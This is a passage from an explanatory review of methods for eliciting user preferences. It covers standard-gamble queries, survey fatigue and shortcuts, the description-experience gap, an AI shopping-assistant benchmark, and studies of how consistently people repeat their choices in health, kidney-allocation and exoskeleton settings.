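After Ana's first answer, her utility for a partly right word is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.75. As before, silence is worth 0.4 to her and the guess has a 60% chance of being partly right. If the word-completion program asks nothing more, it should show the guess, which is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 on average.

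Suppose the program first asks her to choose between a partly right word and SG(0.7). There is a 60% chance that she prefers the partly right word, in which case the word's average utility is 0.85 and showing the guess is worth 0.51. If she prefers the gamble, the word's average utility is 0.6 and showing the guess is worth 0.36, so the program should stay silent, which is worth 0.4. The expected utility before asking is therefore 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.466, which is 0.016 more than the 0.45 expected without the question.

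That gain is small, but Ana will see many such guesses. If the difference between the exact word and a wrong one is worth three seconds of her time, her answer saves about 0.048 seconds per guess. At that rate, it takes about 690 guesses to save the time she spent on a 33-second conceptual question, and 7,500 for a six-minute experiential one. The experiential answer would have to be much more accurate than the conceptual one to justify the extra time.

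A question that doesn't help with one decision may still help with the next. Ana's third question made no difference when the guess had a 60% chance of being partly right, but it could matter if the chance were 50%. So a designer who doesn't yet know which decisions the assistant will face has a reason to measure more than any single decision requires.

### The effort of doing and the effort of imagining

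All of these methods reduce the number of questions, whether the queries are experiential or conceptual, but the remaining questions tire people differently. The effort of experiential queries builds up with each task, while conceptual queries are hard from the first question. People can avoid the effort of imagining by taking a mental shortcut, but in an experiential query they still have to format the phrase.

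The standard way to measure effort is to ask people how demanding they found a task. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The separate scales would be useful here because an experiential session could be more physically demanding and a conceptual one more mentally demanding, even if their total scores were the same.

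*Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) used three of these scales to compare ways for a website to learn a new user's interests. The researchers randomly assigned 518 people to one of four short questionnaires. Everyone then bookmarked articles and pictures they liked, and the researchers tested how well a computer could predict the bookmarks from the answers. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1, and both wrong predictions and missed bookmarks lower it.

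| What people answered | Median time | Effort (1 to 7) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 12 topics interest them | 16 seconds | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Ten items about their personality | 29 seconds | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| Qualities, activities, inspirations and goals they like or have | 38 seconds | 2.26 | 0.34 |
| Whether each of 12 articles and pictures interests them | 55 seconds | 2.53 | 0.30 |

The questionnaire about qualities and goals took more than twice as long as the list of topics, but people found it no more effort, and it gave the best predictions. Rating actual articles and pictures, the closest of the four methods to an experiential query, took longest and felt hardest, but predicted no better than the list of topics. The differences in effort were small, and no task lasted long enough to tire anyone out. Still, the results suggest that time is an unreliable measure of effort.

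Response times are hard to interpret. Someone who answers the fortieth question in half the time the first one took may have got better at the task or stopped thinking about the answers.

Researchers who study choice surveys look at how random the answers are. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly between options such as a fast, expensive route and a slow, cheap one. The usual model gives each option a utility with two parts, one that depends on the option's features and one that is random:

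utility = α × value of the features + random error

Here α, called the scale, shows how strongly the features influence the answer. If option A is better than option B by one unit, the standard formula for these surveys predicts that people choose A 62% of the time when α = 0.5, 73% when α = 1, and 88% when α = 2. If α falls as the survey goes on, people are answering more randomly, perhaps because they are tired or bored. If it rises, they are probably learning how to answer.

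### Do long surveys wear people out?

Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, compared people who answered a survey about high-speed internet service by post with people who answered it online. The survey had eight choices between two services, each with a follow-up question, as their *JAE Data Dictionary* shows. The postal answers stayed equally consistent to the end, while the quality of the online answers declined. Being able to put a paper form aside and come back to it may have helped, but people who reply by post may also be more patient to begin with.

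A year later, in *Response to OMB's "Initial Review"* (2009), the team had to defend a new online survey to American government reviewers who were worried about fatigue. The team had cut the number of features in each choice from five to four and put a different type of question halfway through the eight choices to give people a break.

Much of the concern about fatigue goes back to a 1994 transport study by Bradley and Daly, in which people made up to sixteen choices and the scale fell significantly as they went on. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) returned to the question in *Not bored yet*, analysing five travel surveys with about 7,200 people in total.

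| Survey | People | Choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Toll lanes in Atlanta | 3,819 | 8 |
| Rail time, cost and safety in Britain | 397 | 15 |
| Travel time and cost in Denmark | 2,197 | up to 8 |
| Routes in Sydney | 442 | 16 |
| Routes in a second Australian city | 304 | 16 |

The scale showed no clear downward trend in any of the samples. In one of the Atlanta samples it rose, especially after the fourth choice. In a few cases it dropped at the start and then recovered or fluctuated. Allowing for these changes made almost no difference to the researchers' estimates, such as how much people would pay to save an hour.

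The Danish survey shows that consistency can be misleading. Among non-commuters, the scale was high for the first choice and then fell sharply. The first answers were predictable because many people picked the option on the left.

In all five surveys, each person got the choices in a different random order. This matters because, if everybody gets the harder questions last, their answers will become more random even if they aren't tired. Narrowing a range by halving it has this problem, because its questions about each outcome get harder. A researcher could reduce it by switching between outcomes, so that easy and hard questions come up throughout the session.

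The earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review had mixed results. In one with 16 choices, the last answer was the most reliable. In another, people who made 17 choices answered slightly more randomly than people who made 5, but people who made 9 answered less randomly than either. In two others, answers improved for the first six or nine choices and then got worse. Together, these studies give little reason to worry about the quality of answers to the tenth or even the fifteenth question.

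Few studies ask as many as 54 questions. The internet survey paper defends its survey by citing an experiment in which people answered 12, 24, 48 or 96 choice questions, with equivalent response rates and results. This is encouraging for conceptual queries, but it is weaker evidence about experiential ones. People in these surveys did not have to drive the toll road before choosing, whereas 54 experiential questions would involve more than a thousand small tasks.

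### Getting used to the questionnaire

People can also give consistent answers for the wrong reasons. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (2022), Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue that each extra question provides more information about what a person wants but also gives the person more practice at that particular questionnaire. With practice, people find shortcuts for answering that may have little to do with how they choose in ordinary life.

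In their first experiment, 300 people made 32 choices between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Four boxes hid the amounts and delays, and each box opened when the person moved the mouse over it. People opened boxes 8.9 times on average for the first choice and 4.9 times for the last. They also increasingly compared the two amounts with each other, or the two delays, instead of considering each offer as a whole.

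The shortcuts depended on whether people saw the delays in days or in hours. Comparisons of the delays increased more among those who saw hours, and they also chose the later, larger sum less often, even though the delays were the same length. Yet people's answers didn't become more random. The second half of the experiment repeated the choices from the first with slightly different amounts, and people were equally consistent in both halves, so a researcher who checked only for random answers would have missed the shortcuts.

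The next experiment tested whether this made the answers less useful. Li and colleagues asked 1,308 people 20 questions each about choosing between money now and money later. They estimated each person's patience after one question, after two, and so on, and used each estimate to predict that person's answers in a different set of money choices. The predictions were best after seven or nine questions, depending on which aspect of patience the researchers used, and then got worse.

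They also tried to predict what people reported about their own lives, such as whether they smoked, flossed or paid off their credit cards. These predictions stopped improving after about six questions but didn't get significantly worse. In a separate sample, predictions of 417 people's credit scores stopped improving after seven to ten questions and also didn't get significantly worse.

Their last experiment used eye tracking. Seventy people made 20 choices, each between four laptops with six features. They looked at 77% of the information on the first question and 61% on the last, and focused increasingly on a few features. The researchers also predicted which of six other laptops each person would choose. One participant, drawn at random, received a real laptop. When people made this choice after the 20 questions, the predictions were best if they used only the first six questions, and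 the average predicted probability of the laptop the person chose was 69%. When people made it before the 20 questions, three questions were enough for the best result, which was 56%.

More questions therefore make predictions worse for other choice tasks, but Li and colleagues didn't show this for behaviour outside the study. A cautious reading is that most of the benefit comes from the first ten questions or so. In the money experiment, the program chose each new question to be harder than the last, which may have contributed to the decline in accuracy. Increasing difficulty can't explain the laptop result, since everyone in that experiment answered the same fixed list. However, that result comes from only 70 people who each made a single test choice.

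Hess and colleagues noticed something similar in several of the travel surveys, where people gave more weight to cost or tolls as they went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering what they cared about, while Li and colleagues would suspect that they were taking a shortcut. Only a comparison with choices outside the survey can settle that, and the travel surveys didn't include one.

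This is a problem for a procedure that repeats almost the same question dozens of times. A tired or bored member of Hui and Boutilier's conceptual group could have stopped imagining toolbars and adopted a rule, such as taking the gamble whenever it offers at least a 70% chance of the perfect icon. Such a rule is quick to apply and never produces a contradiction, but it would put the utility of every toolbar between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the person thought of it.

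People who try the toolbars can develop shortcuts too, for example by ignoring the icons and formatting everything by hand. But they also get used to the toolbar itself, as a regular user would. Li and colleagues make a related point that for routine decisions such as grocery shopping, later answers in a questionnaire might predict behaviour better than early ones. For software that people use every day, it's desirable for them to practise with the product but not with the questions. An experiential query provides both kinds of practice, which are difficult to separate.

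Li and colleagues suggest adding breaks, mixing in unrelated questions and varying the format to keep people from developing shortcuts. They also recommend checking how well the first three, four or five answers predict some behaviour outside the task, and dropping later questions if they make the prediction worse.

### When people don't mind the effort

People don't always prefer the method that takes the least effort. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, had 32 people describe their holiday preferences in eight ways and rate how much effort each took and how much they liked it. Sorting 27 complete holidays from best to worst took the most effort and was liked least. For the other methods, the two ratings matched less closely.

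In one method, people moved the mouse to change a cartoon face's expression, showing whether a holiday made them happy, excited or afraid. Rating complete holidays with the face scored 3.9 for effort on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.9 for rating single features such as "hotel" or "Alps" on an ordinary scale. People liked both methods equally, at 4.2.

Pommeranz and colleagues hypothesized, based on a small group made up mainly of students and researchers in information technology, that people may accept more effort if it lets them express more. In two follow-up studies, they found that people's willingness depended on how familiar they were with an item and whether they had an opinion about it, and that people still disliked extra effort when it seemed unnecessary. Although the faces let people express more, holiday rankings based on them matched people's preferences less well than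 rankings based on ordinary ratings, probably because the program combined the emotions too crudely.

An experiential bound query does badly by this standard. After twenty tasks and perhaps six minutes, the person has plenty to say about both toolbars, but the procedure uses only which one they preferred. Hui and Boutilier also asked what participants liked and disliked, but the answers did not affect the next question or the final utilities. If a participant explains that she doesn't mind useless icons as long as there are only a few, that comment is relevant to several of the eighteen outcomes, and using it could save her many tasks.

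## Do people understand what they are being asked?

A conceptual question that takes 33 seconds saves time only if the person understands it. Hui and Boutilier found their conceptual queries hard to explain. To answer one that compares two word completers, Ana has to understand what "7 times out of 10" means, picture programs she has never used, and imagine using them repeatedly.

Researchers have mostly studied these demands separately. Psychologists who study probability usually use small bets because everybody knows what three dollars is worth, so any confusion must come from the odds. Researchers who study unfamiliar products usually leave the odds out.

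### Reading a probability

Even in a bound query, Hui and Boutilier write, a precise probability can be hard to picture. But people can also understand a probability perfectly well and still give it the wrong weight. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people who read about a gamble choose as if unlikely outcomes were likelier than they are, and as if likely outcomes were less likely. In 1992 they fitted a formula to people's choices about winning money:

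w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. A 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19, and an 80% chance gets about 0.61.

This could distort Ana's answers badly. A partly right word is worth 0.75 to her, so she should prefer SG(0.8) to it. But with these weights, SG(0.8) seems worth only 0.61 and SG(0.9) only 0.71, so she turns both down, and the halving procedure puts her utility for a partly right word between 0.9 and 1. At the bottom of the scale, the error goes the other way. If an outcome is worth 0.15 to her, she prefers SG(0.1) to it because that gamble seems worth 0.19, and the procedure puts the outcome between 0 and 0.1.

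The formula describes typical choices about money, and Ana may weigh probabilities more evenly than most people. But if she doesn't, checking her answers for contradictions won't reveal the problem, because she applies the same weights every time.

### Learning the odds by trying

In an experiential query, people see how often things happen instead of reading a number. To find out what difference this makes, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read descriptions, such as "4 points with probability 0.8, otherwise 0" and "3 points for sure". The other half saw two buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, so one button might show 4, 4, 0, 4 while the other showed 3 every time. Students could click as often as they liked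 for free, then chose one button for a draw that paid two cents a point.

There were six problems, with 25 students in each group for each problem. The results for four of them show the pattern.

| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose the riskier option after reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
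| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who sampled. This made the gamble look better to them in the first row, where the rare outcome is getting nothing, and worse in the second, where it is the big prize. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

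One reason is that people don't sample much. The median was 15 clicks per problem, spread over both buttons. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Small samples also tend to underrepresent rare outcomes. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, they should see the prize twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

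Hertwig and colleagues also found that the later clicks mattered more. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks correctly predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Later studies have also found the gap, although it is usually smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collected about 45,000 choices by 4,400 people who had sampled outcomes, and about 31,000 choices by people who had read descriptions. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by choices that gave rare outcomes less weight, and 13.4 when measured by choices that disagreed with prospect theory.

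The average understates the gap for bound queries, though. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. It was much smaller when both options were gambles, and nearly disappeared on the first measure. Bound queries always compare a gamble with a certain outcome, so the 20-point gap is the relevant one.

### When a short trial misleads

People in these studies typically drew 20 times before choosing, and only 14 times when one option was certain. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never came up. People who had missed an outcome still chose decisively, with about 89% of their choices going to the option with the better average in their own sample, compared with 66% for people who had seen every outcome. Wulff and colleagues found that the options looked about twice as far apart in people's samples as in the descriptions. So a short trial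 can make a choice easy by leaving out outcomes that would make it difficult. This is a reason to be careful when people say they found an experiential query easier to answer.

It is harder to determine how much of the gap comes from small samples. Wulff and colleagues consider them the largest cause. But when researchers reduced or removed sampling error in several ways, such as making everyone draw 100 times, gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 points remained, averaging 14.8. That average comes from a particular set of studies and problems, so subtracting it from 20 doesn't give the share due to small samples.

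Some of the methods also create problems. For example, researchers can show one person a description of what another person sampled. If the sampler never saw the risky option pay 32, the description becomes a choice between 0 for sure and 3 for sure. Everyone takes the 3, and the gap between description and experience disappears for a trivial reason.

Wulff and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 3,681 cases where people happened to see outcomes in almost exactly the right proportions. The gap was still there, so small samples are not the whole explanation. People may also weigh odds differently when they have seen them rather than read them.

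Hui and Boutilier's procedure avoided the sampling problem because it showed the toolbars in exactly the stated proportions. Fixing the number of tasks may also have made participants less likely to judge a gamble by its last few toolbars, since Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes had extra influence only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. However, an irritating toolbar may stick in the memory more than a number on a screen.

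If people weigh odds differently after experiencing them, this could also explain the differences between Hui and Boutilier's two groups. In SG(0.8), the worst toolbar is the rare outcome. It should influence people who try the gamble less than people who read about it, so those who try it should like the gamble more and give lower utilities to toolbars near the top of the scale. In SG(0.2), the best toolbar is the rare outcome, so people who try the gamble should like it less and give higher utilities to toolbars near the bottom.

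This explanation fits the only toolbar that scored significantly higher after use, the one with a single useless icon, if people placed it near the bottom of the scale. It could also explain why a perfect icon among ten similar ones scored lower. It fits less well with the higher scores for partly right suggestions, unless people placed those fairly near the bottom too. Only the average utilities, which are unpublished, could settle this. But the explanation requires no change in how much people liked the toolbars, which is another reason not to assume that the experiential group had learned to value help more.

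### Simulated investments

This research matters to financial advisers, whose clients have to choose between funds based on expected returns and risks. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of explaining a risky fund: numbers, sampled returns, a graph, and a "risk tool" that combined them. With the risk tool, people chose how to split their money and watched simulated results accumulate on a chart.

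People who sampled returns or used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund. Those who used the risk tool also remembered the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately, and they were more confident about the fund. They weren't more dissatisfied with their returns afterwards. The recall results suggest that simulation improved people's understanding, whereas a change in how much they invested could have other causes.

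A larger attempt to repeat these findings failed. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) reports four online studies in which 3,804 people divided their money between a safe deposit and a stock over 20 rounds. In the first study, people without earlier practice put 50% to 55% of their money in the stock whichever tool they used, compared with 52% for people who had no tool.

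The tools didn't improve their understanding either. After the game, the researchers asked in how many cases out of 100 the stock would lose money over five years. The average answers in the four groups were between 38 and 40, but the right answer, based on the returns in the study, is about 12. Everyone had played 20 rounds by then, which may have hidden some differences between the tools, but people hadn't learned the odds from the tools or the game.

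In the second study, the stock had a 2% chance in each round of losing about 70% of its value. People who had already played 20 rounds put 40% of their money in the stock if they then read a description, and 54% if they then sampled returns. Here the description seems to have been the better warning, which makes sense because about two-thirds of people who draw 20 returns from such a stock will never see a crash.

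Participants in the original experiments made a single investment, while those in Lejarraga and colleagues' study made 20, with feedback after each, and were shown quarterly rather than annual returns. The repeated rounds can't explain the whole difference, because the tools had no effect even on the first investment. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017), in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, concluded that simulations seem to change how risky an investment looks in the short term, but not what investors do over longer periods. These studies give little reason to expect that letting people sample outcomes will reliably teach them the odds.

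### Once or many times?

Even someone who is good with probabilities may misunderstand how many times they are supposed to imagine the gamble happening. Suppose the choice is between an 80% chance of $4 and $3 for sure. If the gamble happens once, there is a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and a cautious person can sensibly take the $3. If it happens ten times and wins in exactly the stated proportion, it pays $32 in total, while the sure option pays $30. With no risk left, nearly everybody should take the $32.

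Hui and Boutilier asked their conceptual group to imagine using each system repeatedly, which matches the second version. But someone who reads "8 times out of 10" can easily think of a single occasion instead and worry too much about the bad outcome. This mistake is hardly possible in the experiential version, because the person has just done all ten tasks.

When people choose between gambles for money, seeing the outcomes seems to matter more than choosing repeatedly. In an experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose repeatedly between the same six pairs of gambles, with feedback each time. Hertwig and colleagues later gave their students only one choice that counted per problem, partly to see whether the repetition had caused those results. The pattern of choices across the six problems was almost the same in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.93.

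Toolbars differ from money draws because effort accumulates. A third wrong suggestion may annoy someone more than the first, or they may have learned to ignore the suggestions by then, and money draws can't show either effect.

Reminding people that they are choosing for the long run may help somewhat. In one experiment in the review by Wulff and colleagues, people drew 34 times when thinking about the long run and 23 times when thinking about the short run. This shows that people explore more when they expect an option to matter repeatedly, but it doesn't show that they picture the repetition any better.

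### Features people can't judge yet

Economists classify product features by when buyers can judge them, based on work by Nelson in 1970 and by Darby and Karni in 1973. People can judge a search feature, such as price, before they buy. They can judge an experience feature, such as the comfort of a shoe, only by using the product. A credence feature, such as whether a shirt's cotton is organic, is hard to judge even after use, so people have to rely on what others tell them.

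A word completer has features of all these kinds. Ana can easily say how many suggestions she wants to see at once. She probably has to use the program to know whether the suggestions distract her. She could use it for years without discovering that it sends everything she types to the company's servers. She would learn this from one sentence of explanation but not from an experiential query.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply these categories to conversations with AI shopping assistants. They classify a feature by whether a person needs just a question, some examples, or an explanation to form a preference about it. The same feature can therefore belong to different categories for different people.

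In one test, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions on an online form about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. If they asked for examples or an explanation, the form showed them and repeated the question.

Every participant asked for help with at least one of the ten features, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The intended gender of the sweater was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. People rarely asked for explanations, and mostly did so about shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie.

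These results show that a plain question often isn't enough, even for something as familiar as a sweater, but they are weaker evidence that the help worked. The researchers counted any preference people typed as a success and didn't check whether people would keep to it in a shop. No group was asked the same question again without help, so some people might have answered on the second try anyway. Some may also have asked for help out of curiosity, since the form offered it at every step. The participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth, and only seven said they were very familiar with sweaters.

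The examples were also only pictures and text on a screen, which can show what a neckline looks like but not whether the wool itches. Hui and Boutilier's conceptual group already had examples of this kind, in the form of toolbar screenshots, and still found the questions difficult. The sweater study supports adding pictures and explanations to a conceptual query, but it doesn't show how much more people would learn by wearing the sweater.

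### Can AI assistants supply what is missing?

Saracay and colleagues turned these ideas into a user model called CoPref. The simulated user starts with views on only a few features, and the assistant can add others by taking the right actions.

| What the assistant does | Search features | Experience features | Credence features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | Adds them | No effect | No effect |
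| Shows an example | Adds them | Adds them | No effect |
| Explains | Adds them | No effect | Adds them |

Their benchmark, CoShop, tests AI assistants on 300 of these users, who are looking for clothes, films or books. Each user is based on a real customer, and the target is something that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target.

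None of the five language models, which stronger ones have since replaced, succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target in 94.3% of cases when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but the user ended up with the right item in only 27.6% of cases when it had to learn them through conversation, so searching was not its main problem. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when questions alone could bring out every preference, but in 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

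The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features unprompted, although their instructions included a summary of the theory. They also described their examples poorly, often repeating features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. An assistant could therefore do better just by describing more fully the options it already shows.

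It is less clear how well these scores would apply to real shoppers. A language model played the users, and the rules in the table guaranteed that asking about an experience feature would achieve nothing, although real people can often give at least a rough answer. The researchers also sorted features into categories using each customer's past purchases, with some odd results. Only 14% of the simulated clothes buyers could state a price limit when asked, and every book buyer needed an explanation before having a preference about the author.

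CoPref also assumes that one example or explanation is enough, and that people never forget or revise a preference. A more basic simplification is that each simulated user has a target item from the beginning, which fixes the right answer for every feature. Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, much as Slovic does, but the assistant only has to help them discover those answers. If a real shopper had no view about shoulder seams before the conversation, there may be no right answer to discover, and different examples might have led to a different preference.

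## How consistent are the answers?

If a shopper forms her view about shoulder seams only during the conversation, a researcher has no right answer to compare hers with, but can still check whether she answers the same way twice.

People can contradict themselves within a session. Suppose Ana prefers a partly right word to SG(0.7), and ten minutes later prefers SG(0.5) to a partly right word. Her first answer implies that the word's utility is above 0.7 and her second that it is below 0.5, which can't both be true. People also contradict themselves when they rate a clearly better option lower than a worse one.

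People can also answer differently on another day. Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. People can even answer differently on the same day because the question is asked in a different way, as in Slovic's road-safety example. The gap between imagining a toolbar and using it is an inconsistency of this kind.

### Asking again about health

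Health researchers use the standard gamble and the time trade-off to measure how bad an illness is. In the time trade-off, they ask people how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the illness. If the answer is seven years, the illness has a utility of 0.7.

In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, researchers in Lebanon repeated a standard gamble interview with 21 people after three to four weeks. The average utility changed by only 0.009, but individual answers changed much more. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every score stays the same, was 0.667, so very roughly a third of the variation in scores came from people changing their answers. Six of the 21 also changed their minds about which of two very bad health states was worse. The 0.667 may overstate how consistent people were, because each person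 valued eight states, and it's easy to consistently rate a mild state above a severe one.

*Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* found weaker agreement. It used Kendall's tau-a, which compares respondents in pairs and is based on how often the one who gave the higher value the first time also did so the second time. Tau-a was 0.37 and 0.25 for two health states with the standard gamble, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 with the time trade-off. Without ties, 0.25 means that 62.5% of pairs kept the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. People often give round numbers, which creates ties and lowers tau-a, so the adolescents were probably a bit more consistent than these figures suggest.

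Adults were more consistent in *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, a study of complications around childbirth. When they repeated the time trade-off after 3 to 16 days, agreement between their two sets of answers was moderate overall and substantial among patients. The patients may have been more consistent because the outcomes were more real to them, but they also differed from the other groups in other ways.

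A health service that needs the average view of thousands of people can tolerate this inconsistency, because random changes mostly cancel out, but an assistant that acts for Ana can't average her answers with anyone else's.

The wording of the question also matters. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked 101 members of the British public to value three osteoarthritis states twice, once imagining ten years and once imagining the rest of their expected lives. Utilities tended to be lower for the longer period. A conceptual query about software has the same problem, because "imagine using this program" could mean an afternoon or five years.

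### The same two patients, ten times

A bound query ends in a choice rather than a number, so studies that repeat choices are a closer match. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given features such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. People judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats hard to recognise. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three hard.

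The larger of the two experiments analyzed answers from 52 people. They chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer. The paper's summary says that people changed about 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial pairs across both experiments. Its detailed results show 10% to 14% for the pairs that actually divided people.

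Those percentages count departures from a person's usual answer, which makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone who picks patient A 17 times out of 20 departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, but two of her 20 answers drawn at random will differ 27% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers to the same hard pair differed about 20% of the time.

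The answers that changed from one day to another look like close calls, and carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for them. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. On the hard pairs, they took 11 to 14 seconds on average to give their less usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds to give their usual one. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

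Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

The real figure for the general public may be higher. Of the 1,410 participants, 183 failed at least one attention check, and another 823 didn't provide usable answers for three sessions. The 404 who remained were probably more patient and careful than average. The failed checks also show how common outright mistakes are. In the earlier study, one check included a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant, so choosing that patient was clearly a mistake.

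Choosing a font toolbar is very different from choosing who gets a kidney. The pattern probably generalizes better than the percentages, because a halving procedure leads people to the kind of close choices on which they change their minds.

### Two replies to your own question

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how consistently people chose between AI assistant replies when retested. Its 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. A model wrote both replies, but had access to personal details about the participant for only one of them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time.

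People stuck with their first choice 73.9% of the time when they had called a reply "much better", compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Switching to the scale's middle option, "about the same", also counted as not sticking with a choice, so complete reversals may have been rarer than 32%.

I would not file this under hypothetical questions, exactly.

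These people had more or less tried both options on their own questions, since reading a reply is most of what anyone does with one. They still disagreed with themselves about a third of the time. Experiencing the options doesn't guarantee consistent answers when the options are close.

If people have a fixed preference and each answer has the same chance of being wrong, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%, since two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same arithmetic gives the highest accuracy to expect from software that predicts preferences. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's clear preferences. People repeat such choices only 73.9% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 15%. A model that always predicted people's true preferences would therefore match about 85% of their answers, which is well above the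 73.9% repeat rate.

### Walking in the machine again

Some of the best evidence on repeated experiential choices comes from studies of exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear on their legs. Few people can imagine how an extra two centimetres of step length would feel in one, so researchers let them try it by walking.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, had three people take 20 walks each with different step lengths and compare each walk with the one before. (People had trouble remembering more than two walks.) A program estimated each person's utility for every step length. Each person then tried the lengths with the highest, middling and lowest estimates, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three people's rankings matched the program's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The test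 was fairly easy, though, because the estimates for the lengths it used were far apart.

A year later, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, varied six features of the walk at once. After 30 walks, six people each compared their predicted favourite with four random alternatives, and they preferred the favourite in 20 of 24 cases. One person preferred it in only one of four comparisons. The pairs were new, so this wasn't a true retest, and a wrong prediction may come from an error in the program rather than the person's inconsistency. *ROIAL* (2020), a related project that also asked exoskeleton users to rate their walks, lists the high noise in those ratings as a limitation and leaves measuring it to future work.

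Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, had 24 people repeat the same task several times. They adjusted the strength and timing of a motorised ankle exoskeleton by touching a blank grid on a tablet, so they could judge the settings only by how walking felt. One person's preferred strength typically varied by 1.7 newton-metres between attempts, while preferences across people ranged from 7.9 to 19.4. Preferred timing varied by 1.5% of the walking cycle between attempts, with a range across people of about 5%. Relative to the differences between people, individuals were quite consistent about strength and less so about timing.

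*Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* (Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues, 2018) helps explain why repeated choices vary. Eight people with an artificial foot each used a dial five times to find their favourite stiffness, starting from a different point each time. A person's choices varied by about 14% around their average. In a separate test, people could reliably feel a change of about 8%, and those who could feel smaller changes also chose more consistently. So part of the variation came from people being unable to tell neighbouring settings apart, and that part does them little harm.

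These figures aren't comparable with the kidney ones. Picking a stiffness 14% away from last time is a small adjustment, whereas changing 14% of one's answers means choosing the other patient in each of those cases. The wearers of the artificial foot also made their five choices in one session, apart from one who had misunderstood the task and came back another day, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would have chosen the same stiffness a week later.

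### Trying against watching

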